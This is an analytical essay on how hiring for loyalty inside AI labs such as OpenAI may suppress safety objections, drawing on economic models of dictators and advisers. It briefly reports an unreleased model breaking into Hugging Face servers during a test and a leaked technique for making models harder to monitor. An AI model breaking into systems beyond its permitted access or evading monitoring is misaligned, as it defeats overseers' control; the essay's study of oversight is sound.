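# Hiring for Loyalty and Safety Dissent Inside AI Labs

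## How a safety objection travels through an AI lab, and what loyalty means

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large AI models and offers them to the public or to businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known, and its rivals include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs employ researchers to find out what harm a new model could do if people misuse it or lose control of it, and to build safeguards. The researchers answer to the executives who decide when the model goes on sale. Sooner or later, one of them raises a safety objection, which is a claim that a model, test, release or practice is too dangerous as planned.

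What happens to a safety objection depends partly on whom the lab has hired. Rulers often appoint loyal subordinates over people who are better at the job, including at judging risks. Employees of all kinds often keep quiet or leave when they disagree with their superiors. If both patterns hold in AI labs, a lab could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still miss a crucial objection.

### From a failed test to a changed plan

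In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to release a model on a Monday. One week earlier, a tester tries the final version on a set of requests for help making a biological weapon. The previous version refused all of them, but this one answers a few. The tester does not yet know whether the safeguard or the test is broken. Meanwhile, the sales staff have promised customers a date. Before the result can change the release, someone must notice it and report it, managers must pass the report up, and a person with authority must change the plan.

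Noticing a problem with a model requires a test, a person to run it, and enough competence to see that a handful of odd answers matters. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had no monitoring running on that model. The company had underestimated it, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Staff cannot base an objection on data their lab doesn't collect. A lab whose staff all share the leader's expectations about a model also risks missing problems, because they will tend to look in the same places. The size and standing of the testing teams matter too, though outsiders may struggle to establish either. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness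 team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

Once the tester has seen the failure, she can stay and raise it with people who could fix it (voice), keep it to herself (silence), or leave, with or without a public explanation (exit). Voice and exit are the economist Albert Hirschman's terms. Speaking up a week before a release is risky. She will have alarmed the company for nothing if the test turns out to be faulty, and she may face retaliation for raising the concern even if the test is sound. Someone who owes the job to the chief executive's favour has more to lose in either case.

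Hiring for agreement does damage by making employees less likely to become concerned in the first place. An employee who already shares the chief executive's confidence in the model may look at the same answers and sincerely believe they are just a glitch. Promising to protect people who speak up won't help in this case, because the employee has no concern to report.

Managers then condense what they hear. A report that the model gave usable answers to four weapons requests out of sixty can become, two levels up, a line about minor regressions under investigation. Some filtering is necessary because a chief executive has no time to hear about every anomaly, and a competent manager improves the report by having the tester run the test again. Filtering becomes a problem when a manager leaves things out to please the person who promoted him. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's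 rulebook for severe risks, gives testers there at least one way to check what was reported, since it lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the safety recommendation that followed, within limits for highly sensitive information.

Whoever can alter the release can now delay it, add a safeguard, restrict who gets the model, or go ahead. Going ahead is sometimes right, because the test may have been at fault. A lab can therefore handle objections well without always accepting them, as long as each one reaches someone competent without being watered down and that person decides it on its merits. Ordinary staff can rarely alter a release themselves. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argued that AI researchers have unusual influence over their employers, but conceded that perhaps no single employee could stop a release.

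An objection must pass every step in sequence, so small losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of success. The objection then has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting through. One weak manager who lowers the chance at a single step to 70% reduces the overall chance to 51%, while a hiring policy that lowers it to 70% at all four steps reduces the overall chance to 24%. Hiring therefore deserves attention apart from the conduct of any one boss, because the same hiring preference can affect the tester, the managers and the decision-maker at once.

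Labs can also work around the weak steps. A protected channel is a route for objections that the leader cannot close and whose users are shielded from punishment. It lets the tester bypass her managers, but it doesn't help if nobody noticed the failure. An outside evaluator, an independent body with access to a lab's models, staff or systems, can notice some failures itself. Under OpenAI's framework, every employee can report suspected breaches of the framework or problems with how the company applies it, and the company commits to investigating. But OpenAI writes and runs that policy itself, so having the route does not establish that it is fully protected.

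### Loyalty to a person, an employer and a mission

In the argument about rulers, loyalty means willingness to support a particular leader even against one's own judgement or interest. People at AI labs often use the word, or related words such as trust and commitment, to mean attachment to the company or to its stated purpose. These three attachments usually lead people to act the same way, so they are hard to tell apart until they conflict, as when a model fails a test a week before release.

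Suppose the chief executive badly wants to keep the Monday release date. A tester loyal to the chief executive drops her objection once she learns this. A tester loyal to the company thinks about its reputation and revenue, so she tells her manager, perhaps forcefully, but nobody outside. A third tester cares most about the mission, which at OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. She objects, objects again if her manager ignores her, and may resign if the release goes ahead. She is the most committed to the mission of the three but the least loyal to the chief executive, who would remove her if he or she selected staff by how readily they fall in line.

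Strong commitment to a lab's mission can go naturally with open disagreement with its management, as an open letter from October 2026 shows. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They called the mission "central to our lives", said they were proud to have worked at OpenAI, and urged former colleagues to keep holding it to its mission. They also pressed the company to honour a public commitment that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the month before to give independent evaluators ongoing access. The three described themselves this way after losing their jobs, so the letter is thin evidence of their motives.

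OpenAI gave a different account. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The researchers also appealed to trust, saying they wanted safety staff to be able to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with one another and with outside experts. The company meant being able to trust employees with its secrets and the researchers meant employees being able to speak without fear, so a lab could have plenty of one kind of trust and very little of the other.

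Leader-centric hiring means choosing, promoting or keeping people for their ties to the leader or their agreement with the leader. The term also covers dismissals, since a leader can reshape a staff by deciding who stays. It is hard to identify from outside, because a chief executive who hires an old colleague may be rewarding a friend or may know that the colleague is good. One rough test is whether a different chief executive with the same goals for the company would have made the same choice.

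Hiring for commitment to a mission is different from hiring for loyalty to a leader, but it can turn into that when the leader defines what the mission requires. The Brookings commentary mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical. The phrase could describe people who believe in the leader's judgement, who will be poor critics of it, or people who believe the technology is dangerous, who might be very persistent critics.

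### Who can order a change: three bodies at OpenAI

The chief executive runs a large lab, and the board of directors can overrule or replace them. Safety committees report to one or the other. Korbak and his co-authors addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety. These three bodies differ greatly in what they can order.

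The Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, it reviews test reports, judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and can ask for more testing. It can only recommend whether to release a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", and also appoints its chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted that OpenAI did not name the members when it published these rules in April 2025. Of the three bodies, this one is the most exposed to leader-centric hiring, because the person whose plans it reviews chooses its members and can decline to renew a difficult member's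 term.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or require a different one. The committee's authority became more explicit in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. The nonprofit would keep control of the new company, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The conditions in Delaware News (2025) let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

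The committee also has a wider remit than the framework, which concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). The dangers under discussion included chatbots that damage users' mental health. The committee could therefore consider an objection that falls below the Safety Advisory Group's thresholds.

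The committee's independence from the chief executive depends on its members. Altman was once a member but had left by September 2024, when Kolter became chair. At the time of the reorganisation, the nonprofit and the company had the same directors, except that Kolter served only the nonprofit. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the plan, pointed out in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* that this overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors, because the nonprofit's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. However, in decisions on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, ranked this duty the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

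A later appointment suggests that committee members do not have to agree with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he would serve on the committee although he believed the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Neither the Preparedness Framework nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document written to meet Californian and European law, gives the Mission Advisory Council a part in release decisions or the power to order anything. The council may still have influence.

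These arrangements may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework's thresholds to a new model on September 1. Under the rules as they stood, the invented tester's failed test could reach the Safety Advisory Group by Wednesday, and the group could recommend a delay on Thursday. The chief executive could still release the model on Monday, but the Safety and Security Committee could stop the release if someone told it in time.

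### Three views

The first view is that hiring for loyalty silences dissent, because an insecure leader (one who faces a real chance of removal) prefers dependent subordinates, who notice less, say less and report less to those above them. The second is that safety work needs trust and shared purpose, because people who handle dangerous secrets and argue over uncertain risks must be able to rely on one another. The third is that scarce staff restrain leaders, because researchers with a strong outside option (a good position available elsewhere or under another leader) can object or leave with little harm to themselves but great harm to the lab.

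## The case that insecure leaders prefer loyal subordinates to able ones

Leaders depend on good warnings, but they may still have reason to appoint poor judges of danger. In *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that the skill that lets a subordinate recognise a serious threat to the ruler also lets him recognise a good moment to join it. A ruler who understands this may deliberately pass over the better candidate, even if she isn't vain and can tell who is able. She has more reason to do so as her position weakens.

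Their argument is a mathematical model, an invented situation simple enough that its consequences follow exactly from a few assumptions. Sonin later explained it in a Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, calling it a "toy model" and comparing it to the models of the atom in high school physics. He wrote that such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often impractical for precise forecasts.

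### Why the better judge is cheaper to bribe

A ruler hires a vizier, as a sultan's chief minister was once called. Then an enemy appears. The enemy is strong with probability q and otherwise weak. A strong enemy will overthrow the ruler unless she prepares a defence, which costs her C and always works. A weak enemy will fail whatever she does. She cannot tell the two apart, so she relies on the vizier to warn her.

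The vizier's competence, θ, is the probability that he recognises a weak enemy as weak. Otherwise he takes the weak enemy for strong, but he never mistakes a strong enemy for a weak one. A vizier with θ = 1 is therefore always right, while one with θ = 0 sees every enemy as strong, so his warnings carry no information. Competence is valuable to the ruler because it saves her from paying for defences she doesn't need.

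The chance that the vizier sees a strong enemy, rightly or wrongly, is

P = q + (1 − q)(1 − θ).

Once he has seen one, the chance that the enemy really is strong is

μ = q/P.

Suppose that the enemy is strong with probability q = 0.3. A mediocre vizier with θ = 0.2 will see a strong enemy 86% of the time and be right in only 35% of those cases, which is barely better than the 30% he started with. An able vizier with θ = 0.9 will see a strong enemy 37% of the time and be right in 81% of those cases.

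The enemy now offers the vizier a bribe, R, to keep quiet. The enemy can pay it only after taking power. If the vizier warns the ruler, she survives and pays him his wage, w. If he keeps quiet, he collects R when the enemy turns out to be strong and gets nothing when the enemy turns out to be weak. His silence is therefore worth μR to him on average, and he stays loyal if

w ≥ μR.

A vizier will betray the ruler for any bribe above w/μ. With a wage of 1, that threshold is about 2.9 for the mediocre vizier and about 1.2 for the able one. The enemy can buy the able vizier for less because he is surer of collecting the bribe, not because he is greedier.

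A ruler might hope to fix this with threats instead of wages. The trouble is that she can punish a traitor only if she is still in power, and a traitor who has judged the odds correctly expects her to be gone. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, built a more general version of the model that makes this visible. In that version θ runs from one half to 1 and is the chance that the aide reads the ruler's position correctly, whether she is vulnerable or safe. A surviving ruler inflicts a punishment π (pi) on an aide who lied to her. The smallest bribe that will tempt an aide who believes she is vulnerable is

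R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ)]·(w + π),

where q is now the chance that the ruler is vulnerable. The fraction in brackets gives the odds that the aide has misread the situation and the ruler is in fact safe. The punishment counts only in proportion to those odds.

Threats work best on aides who are unsure of their own judgment. With q = 0.3 again, a wage of 1 and a punishment of 5, an aide with θ = 0.6 holds out until the bribe reaches about 10.3, and one with θ = 0.9 until about 2.6. If the ruler makes the punishment ten times as harsh, the θ = 0.9 aide holds out until about 14. For an aide who is never wrong, the fraction is zero, so he holds out only until the bribe reaches 1, his wage, however harsh the punishment.

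### How the ruler chooses

The ruler picks her vizier and his wage before any enemy appears. Let Y be the value to her of staying in power, and suppose that the bribe is equally likely to be any amount between zero and A. The chance that a vizier who sees a strong enemy stays loyal is then the share of possible bribes too small to turn him, F = w/(μA). She keeps power unless the enemy is strong and the vizier sells out. She pays the wage unless he betrays her, and she pays for a defence each time he warns her. On average this leaves her with

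Y·[1 − q(1 − F)] − w·[1 − P(1 − F)] − C·P·F.

The competence and wage that make this sum as large as possible are

θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1 − q)

w* = ((A + Y)/2)·√(qC/A) − C.

The asterisks mark the ruler's best choices. The first square root is the probability that the vizier sees a strong enemy (P), and the second is his confidence when he does (μ). A higher cost of defence makes false alarms more expensive, so the ruler hires a more competent vizier. Larger potential bribes lead her to hire a less competent one.

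Suppose the largest possible bribe is A = 10, power is worth Y = 20 and a defence costs C = 4. The table compares the ruler's choices when the chance of a strong enemy is 0.30 and when it is 0.35.

| | q = 0.30 | q = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Vizier's competence, θ* | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Vizier's wage, w* | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Chance he takes a weak enemy for a strong one | 81% | 90% |
| Chance he stays loyal after seeing a strong enemy | 35% | 43% |
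| Ruler's chance of losing power | 19.6% | 19.9% |

When the danger rises modestly, the ruler hires a vizier who is just over half as competent and pays him about a third more. This keeps her chance of losing power almost steady, whereas it would have risen to about 24.5% had she kept the original vizier at the original wage. The choice makes sense for her, but anyone who depends on the vizier's judgement for other purposes is worse off.

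The example values power above the largest bribe because the formulas require it. Competence cannot be negative, so C must be at least qA. The wage cannot be negative either, so (A + Y)/2 must be at least √(AC/q). If C is at least qA, that square root is at least A, and so Y must be at least A too. The 2011 paper assumes the reverse, that Y is below A. Under that assumption, at least one of the two formulas gives an impossible negative number, and the ruler's best choice is a corner solution, meaning one at an edge of the permitted range, such as a wage of zero. The paper states that its qualitative results carry over to corner solutions, so the argument can rest on the direction of the effects but not on the formulas or the figures in the table.

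In the 2026 version, the effect runs in the same direction without that restriction. The aide can err both ways, and bribes can follow many patterns, not just an even spread between zero and A. Egorov and Sonin proved that the ruler chooses a less competent aide when she has more to lose from being overthrown, and a more competent one when precautions are more expensive. The proof covers only rulers who benefit from having an adviser. A ruler with a great deal to lose and cheap precautions would always take them, so she would not need an adviser to tell her when to do so.

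### How a ruler's advice gets worse over time

The ruler's choice depends on what she stands to lose, so her prospects after leaving office matter as much as the strength of her enemies. The 2011 paper applied this to succession and concluded that secure rulers hire abler people. The 2026 version follows a series of rulers to show how security can disappear.

In that version, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. Execution removes a rival who might come back and lowers the chance of a challenge in the next period. It also gives the winner a reputation for killing, so whoever defeats her later will expect her to kill again if she returns to power, and will therefore kill her first. This makes losing much more dangerous for a ruler who has repressed her opponents, and she responds by appointing more loyal and less competent aides. Their poor advice makes a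 disastrous decision more likely.

Rulers can avoid this path if they spare one another. A deposed ruler then keeps some hope of returning, so losing power matters less and rulers can risk appointing able advisers. For example, Egorov and Sonin noted that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once. But the model always has a second stable outcome in which every ruler represses, because a ruler who expects execution regardless of her record gains nothing by showing mercy. Where both outcomes are possible, advisers are at least as competent under mercy as under repression.

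A ruler can also protect herself by consulting two aides instead of one. Neither can be sure what the other will tell her, so treason becomes riskier for both, and she can safely appoint abler people than if she relied on one. This favours committees, even those whose members the leader picks, but a ruler with more to lose still chooses less competent members.

Egorov and Sonin use the model to explain a wider kind of failure than treason. A ruler surrounded by weak judges gets poor advice on every subject, including those on which nobody has any reason to betray her, and ends up in what they call an "informational bubble". They attribute Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to this sort of failure rather than to any adviser who wanted Vladimir Putin to fall. As evidence that he had come to prefer loyalty, they cite his appointment of as many as seven former bodyguards to high government positions.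 The claim about bubbles matters most for an AI lab, where the question is whether staff chosen for loyalty would misjudge a dangerous AI system, but it is also the claim with the least mathematical support. Competence in Egorov and Sonin's model is skill at a single task, judging how vulnerable the ruler is. Their argument extends to bad advice on wars or economic policy only if people who are poor at that task are also poor at others. That may often be true, but someone who misjudges palace intrigue can still be an excellent engineer.

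The historical evidence is weaker than the logic, and Egorov and Sonin described it as anecdotal. In The Moscow Times, Sonin gave the example of Adolf Hitler, who in the last months of the Second World War replaced professional military leaders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. That example fits the theory, but supporting cases are easy to find if one looks for them, and other cases seem to contradict it. Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, brought in competent economic reformers in the late 1950s, two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin replied that repression in Spain had fallen sharply beforehand, as their model requires. Statistical studies of large numbers of appointments are a better test than anecdotes on either side.

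In his column, Sonin also pointed out a limit on how far a ruler can favour loyalty over competence. Several Russian ministers had spoken out against a law that members of parliament would not criticise. His explanation was that ministers have more responsibility, so a ruler cannot let them be as incompetent as members of parliament. If he is right, the preference for loyalty should vary between posts in the same regime and be weakest where a bad appointment would do the most visible harm.

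### When able people can find another patron

A ruler may prefer mediocre subordinates even if the able ones have no special knowledge of her weaknesses. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) derives this result from what happens to subordinates after the ruler falls. In the model, a subordinate decides how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. The subordinate also does a separate job, such as running economic policy, and the ruler can hire someone who is good or bad at it. When she loses power, her successor may hire people who are out of work.

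An able minister has less to fear from a change of ruler than a mediocre one, because the next ruler will probably want him, while the mediocre minister may never hold office again. Suppose the post is worth 10 to either man, and a new ruler would have a 70% chance of rehiring the able minister and a 10% chance of rehiring the mediocre one. If the current ruler fell, the able minister would lose 3 on average and the mediocre one 9. The mediocre minister will therefore fight harder to keep her in power, even if he likes her no better than the able one does.

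In Egorov and Sonin's model, the kind of competence that endangers a ruler is skill at judging the political odds, so he could safely hire a brilliant economist who knew nothing about plots. In Zakharov's model, the economist's brilliance is a problem because it gives him good alternatives to serving the ruler. Rulers would therefore be reluctant to hire able people even for technical posts far from any intrigue.

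Zakharov also found that rulers who care more about economic performance hire abler subordinates and lose power sooner. Since these rulers tend to leave early, this would help to explain why long-serving dictators don't run better economies despite having had longer to learn the job. Another finding is that rulers choose incompetent subordinates more often when they give more weight to the future. A ruler who hopes to govern for decades has more to lose from being removed than one who cares mainly about this year's results, and so has more reason to reject a capable but disloyal minister.

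Able people with outside options can weaken a leader without betraying anyone, simply by leaving. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) models rival political teams in which only the winners get a reward. Partway through the contest, news arrives, such as an opinion poll. If it is bad enough, talented members quit for better prospects elsewhere, and their departure can end a campaign that might have recovered. A leader may therefore prefer less talented followers who will stay.

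The same thing can happen in companies. Dessein and Garicano described a start-up that attracts staff with shares and modest salaries. Its best people may leave when a profitable sale or stock-market listing starts to look unlikely, and bring the company down. Unlike a political candidate, the founder can design the rewards, but money only partly solves the problem. A talented employee will stay through bad news only if paid more than he could earn elsewhere, and the founder may find that too expensive. Followers who believe in the cause are less likely to leave, which makes the trade-off between talent and loyalty less severe.

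Their model differs from Egorov and Sonin's on what a weak leader does. When two teams are evenly matched, both leaders have reason to hire for loyalty. When one team is clearly ahead, both may hire for talent. The favourite can do so because her staff have little reason to leave a likely winner. The underdog does so because she has almost no chance of winning after bad news, even if her staff stay, so she chooses staff for the case where the news is good. A leader in serious trouble would then hire the best people she could get, whereas Egorov and Sonin's weak dictator hires for loyalty.

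### When the subordinate wants the top job

So far the challenger has come from outside, but in many real coups it is the ruler's own deputy. The political scientists Spencer Pantoja, Scott Gehlbach and Zhaotian Luo have been working on a model of that case. Their early summary, in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (2025), starts from a difference between dictators and ordinary employers. An employer and an employee can both rely on courts to enforce their contract, and they agree about which of them is the employer. No court can enforce a dictator's promises to a deputy, and the deputy may be able to take the dictator's place.

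Economists call an agreement that holds without a court to enforce it a relational contract. Each side keeps its promises because the other can punish it for breaking them. An ordinary employee can quit if a boss breaks promises, but a dictator's deputy may not be able to, since the dictator could treat quitting as a betrayal and imprison or kill him. He can attempt a coup instead. In this model, the threat of a coup makes the ruler keep her promises, and she has to share enough of the benefits of power to make a coup unattractive.

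An able deputy brings in more for the ruler but is also more dangerous. He is better placed to seize power, and he has more to gain from it because he would be better at keeping it. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), a programme of conference papers, rulers who govern through deputies choose people who are neither too competent nor too incompetent, and competent rulers are more willing to recruit competent deputies.

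Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, named the model's three outcomes after historical figures. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years in the 1970s, had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister. A ruler goes without a deputy if she is too inept to be confident of winning a contest for power, or if holding office is so lucrative that any deputy would be tempted to seize it. Vyacheslav Molotov, Joseph Stalin's right-hand man, stands for the middling deputy, who is useful but no rival. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his time in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who later succeeded him. Atatürk could risk having such an able deputy because he was so capable himself. Gehlbach considers such partnerships the exception.

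This model differs from earlier ones mainly in predicting that the ruler will choose a middling deputy. In the earlier models, the ruler gives up competence to gain loyalty and, if frightened enough, might choose the least competent candidate. In this model, a deputy who contributes too little isn't worth the share of power he would demand, so a ruler with only poor candidates will leave the post empty. A vacancy might therefore be as strong a sign of insecurity as a bad appointment.

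The three authors illustrate the model with well-known regimes, but these summaries include no test of it on data. The model's assumptions about quitting fit a dictator's court much better than a company, where a disappointed deputy can resign and join a competitor.

### What the models imply for a leader who fears removal

Suppose the chief executive of an AI lab has to appoint a new head of testing at a time when she expects the board to consider dismissing her. The head of testing will learn about failed tests before the board does, and will be well placed to judge which of them could end the chief executive's career. A board member who wants her gone could hint that the head of testing would be promoted under her successor. The same person would therefore know about both dangerous models and the leader's vulnerability, as Egorov and Sonin's argument requires. Their model implies that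 she will choose someone with weaker judgment than a secure leader would, and pay that person well. The effect should be strongest in the posts that reveal most about her weaknesses, and should shrink if she can expect a comfortable exit. The stakes are already lower than a dictator's, because a dismissed chief executive does not face execution.

It is less clear that the model implies subordinates will keep quiet about dangers. The ruler wants to hear every warning the vizier has, and the vizier is disloyal when he withholds one. In the 2011 version, a less competent vizier gives too many warnings, because his only mistake is to take weak enemies for strong ones. A lab that fitted this version would have a testing team that raised the alarm over harmless models. In the 2026 version, the aide can also miss a real danger, in which case the chief executive would hear too little. Both versions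 concern whether the subordinate judges the danger correctly and reports it truthfully. They do not include a leader who resents a true warning, or an employee who objects on principle with nothing to gain. Economists' models of firms in which staff learn to echo their managers come closer to these cases.

Zakharov's model implies that a chief executive who hopes to stay for many years would favour people whose careers depend on hers, in engineering and sales as much as in testing. An outsider could look for this by asking how easily her appointees would find equivalent jobs if she left. If rival labs would hire them all within a week, their careers depend little on hers, and the effect should be weak. A chief executive who plans to retire next year has less reason to favour dependent people, even if her board is hostile.

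If the threat to a chief executive comes from inside the lab, as in Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model, the sign to look for is the lack of a strong deputy. She would keep important responsibilities for herself or give them to someone useful but unlikely to replace her. Objections would then reach her through fewer people with the standing to argue. A highly capable chief executive could still appoint a strong deputy despite the threat, so having one does not by itself show that she feels safe.

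The models differ most on what a leader does when she is close to losing. Egorov and Sonin would expect her to surround herself with loyalists. Dessein and Garicano would expect her to choose loyalists in a close contest, but able people once she is far behind and only a run of good news could save her. If a chief executive with little support left on the board spent her last months recruiting the best safety researchers in the field, that would be evidence for Dessein and Garicano's account and against Egorov and Sonin's.

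## The case that safety work needs trust and shared purpose

Even a chief executive whose job is secure may want like-minded staff to help her lab handle dangerous models with care. She has to share secrets with hundreds of people, let them make choices she will never see, and rely on them to carry out plans that some of them opposed. Defenders of hiring for shared purpose argue that all of this is safer when staff want what the lab is trying to achieve.

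Labs recruit for trust and shared purpose. Anthropic calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization" on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. It says its mission lets staff "act swiftly together" and is "the final arbiter in our decisions". Interviewers ask engineers and researchers what motivates them, and for other posts they look for a genuine interest in the mission.

### Trusting people with dangerous information

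Some of what safety staff know would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If a tester finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, her report also serves as instructions for misusing the model. Executives who don't trust their employees to keep the report secret will show it to very few of them, leaving fewer people to spot its mistakes or fix the safeguards.

Leaks can also set back safety work. In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a supposed technique that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed denied leaking the story. Korbak and colleagues wrote that it had "undermined our own work" to get AI companies to jointly limit such techniques. They did not explain how, and the claim helped their defence, because it gave them a reason not to leak. Their claim is still plausible,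 because companies are unlikely to discuss technical plans with rivals whose staff might leak them.

OpenAI's call for "a high degree of trust", which Chan reported, is part of this argument. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work".

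Korbak and his co-authors wanted the company to earn trust as well. They asked it to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and argued that close contact with outsiders had been essential to building trust during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An employee can't work quickly with an outside evaluator if she has to guess which conversation will get her fired.

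Clear rules would serve both sides, and neither side's idea of trust requires staff to agree with the chief executive. Secrecy therefore gives labs good reason to hire discreet people, but little reason to prefer agreeable ones. Leaders may confuse the two traits, though, because someone who argues loudly against a release can seem likely to call a reporter. Secrecy also makes each insider's willingness to object more important, because if only twelve people know about a failed test, nobody else can protest when the lab ignores it.

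### Freedom and candour among people who agree

Shared aims also let managers supervise less and hear more. The economist Eric Van den Steen has built a series of models that explain why. He defines corporate culture as shared beliefs about what will work and shared preferences about what people want. In his 2010 model, as summarised in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019), these lead to more delegation, less monitoring, higher motivation, faster coordination, less office politics and more communication. They also lead to less experimentation and less information gathering.

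Agreement helps because it removes conflicts that managers would otherwise have to handle. A manager who lets an employee decide something risks a decision she would not have made herself. That risk is smaller if the employee sees the matter as she does, so she delegates more and checks less. The employee tries harder because he thinks the plan will work. He also has less reason to withhold information, since people who disagree are tempted to share only the facts that favour their own side.

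The costs also come from shared belief. If everyone expects a plan to work, nobody sees much point in trying another, or in paying for a test they expect to confirm what they already think. The benefits don't depend on the belief being true, since a team that wrongly believes a model is safe can be as motivated and as frank with one another as a team that is right.

Van den Steen also studied how people in a firm come to share beliefs. Firms screen applicants, applicants choose firms whose outlook they like, and colleagues learn from the same experiences. The chief executive's beliefs have particular influence, and the culture survives staff turnover. He predicted that a firm's culture would be stronger where employees make important decisions, as they do in AI labs. A lab's staff could therefore drift towards the leader's beliefs without anyone deciding to hire for agreement. But Hongyi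 Li showed in a 2016 model that fast growth can fragment a firm's culture and that the fragments may persist after growth ends. A lab that has expanded quickly may be less united than it claims.

Some employers look for candour directly. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the architect of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, values people who can think "I'm probably wrong" and try something else. Such people are easy to correct, but that doesn't mean they are quick to agree with the boss. The trait suits designers better than testers, though, because testers might doubt themselves and drop a valid warning.

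### Carrying out a decision one opposed

Suppose the chief executive postpones a release for a month so that engineers can add a filter for questions about weapons. Some of the engineers who have to build the filter argued that it was unnecessary. If they build it grudgingly, the lab will end up with a delay and a bad filter. Defenders of shared purpose want people to argue freely before a decision and then work wholeheartedly on whatever the lab decides.

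Orders alone won't produce that effort, as Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, showed. In his model, a manager and an employee disagree about which of two options, X or Y, is right. Each of them makes one choice, and the chance that their project succeeds is

Q = αd₁ + βd₂e.

Here d₁ is 1 if the employee chose correctly and 0 if he did not, and d₂ is the same for the manager. The employee's effort is e, and it helps only if the manager chose correctly. The weights α and β set how much the employee's choice and his effort matter. Success is worth γ to the employee, and effort lowers his payoff by βe²/2.

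The manager chooses X. If the employee gives X a probability b of being right, his best level of effort is

e = γb.

With γ = 1, an employee who gives X a 30% chance puts in an effort of 0.3, and one who gives it a 70% chance puts in 0.7. The manager can order the doubter to choose X, and the doubter will obey if the penalty for defiance is at least αγ(1 − 2b), where b is the chance he gives X. That comes to 0.16 when α is 0.4. But the penalty doesn't change what he believes, so his effort stays at 0.3.

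The manager can also run a test and let the employee see the result. Van den Steen assumed that the test is too weak to change the manager's mind, so she runs it only to persuade the employee. He found that she has more reason to run it when the employee's effort matters more. He also noted that "hiring for fit" may often let a manager avoid choosing between motivated staff and cooperative staff. This is consistent with evidence that public servants work better for politicians whose ideology they share.

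His arithmetic can be extended slightly to compare doubters with employees who already agree with the manager. Suppose the test is right 75% of the time and X is correct. On average, the test will raise the doubter's effort from 0.30 to 0.45, but the believer's only from 0.70 to 0.77. A manager surrounded by believers therefore has less than half as much to gain from the test and is more likely to skip it. Doubters would have made her produce evidence that others in the lab could have used, even if she had learned nothing from it.

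The case for uniting behind a decision is also weaker when the decision itself may be dangerous. An engineer can in good conscience build a filter they think is a waste of time, but if they think a release could kill people, they have good reason to object again, particularly if the lab could not undo the release.

### A team whose job is to find faults

Van den Steen's main result assumes that effort is worth more on a good project than on a bad one. That is usually true of carrying out a plan, but looking for the plan's faults is worth most when the plan is bad. He did not analyse this corrective work, but he conjectured that it would reverse his result. Intuitively, a tester who is confident in a model expects to find nothing, so has little reason to search hard.

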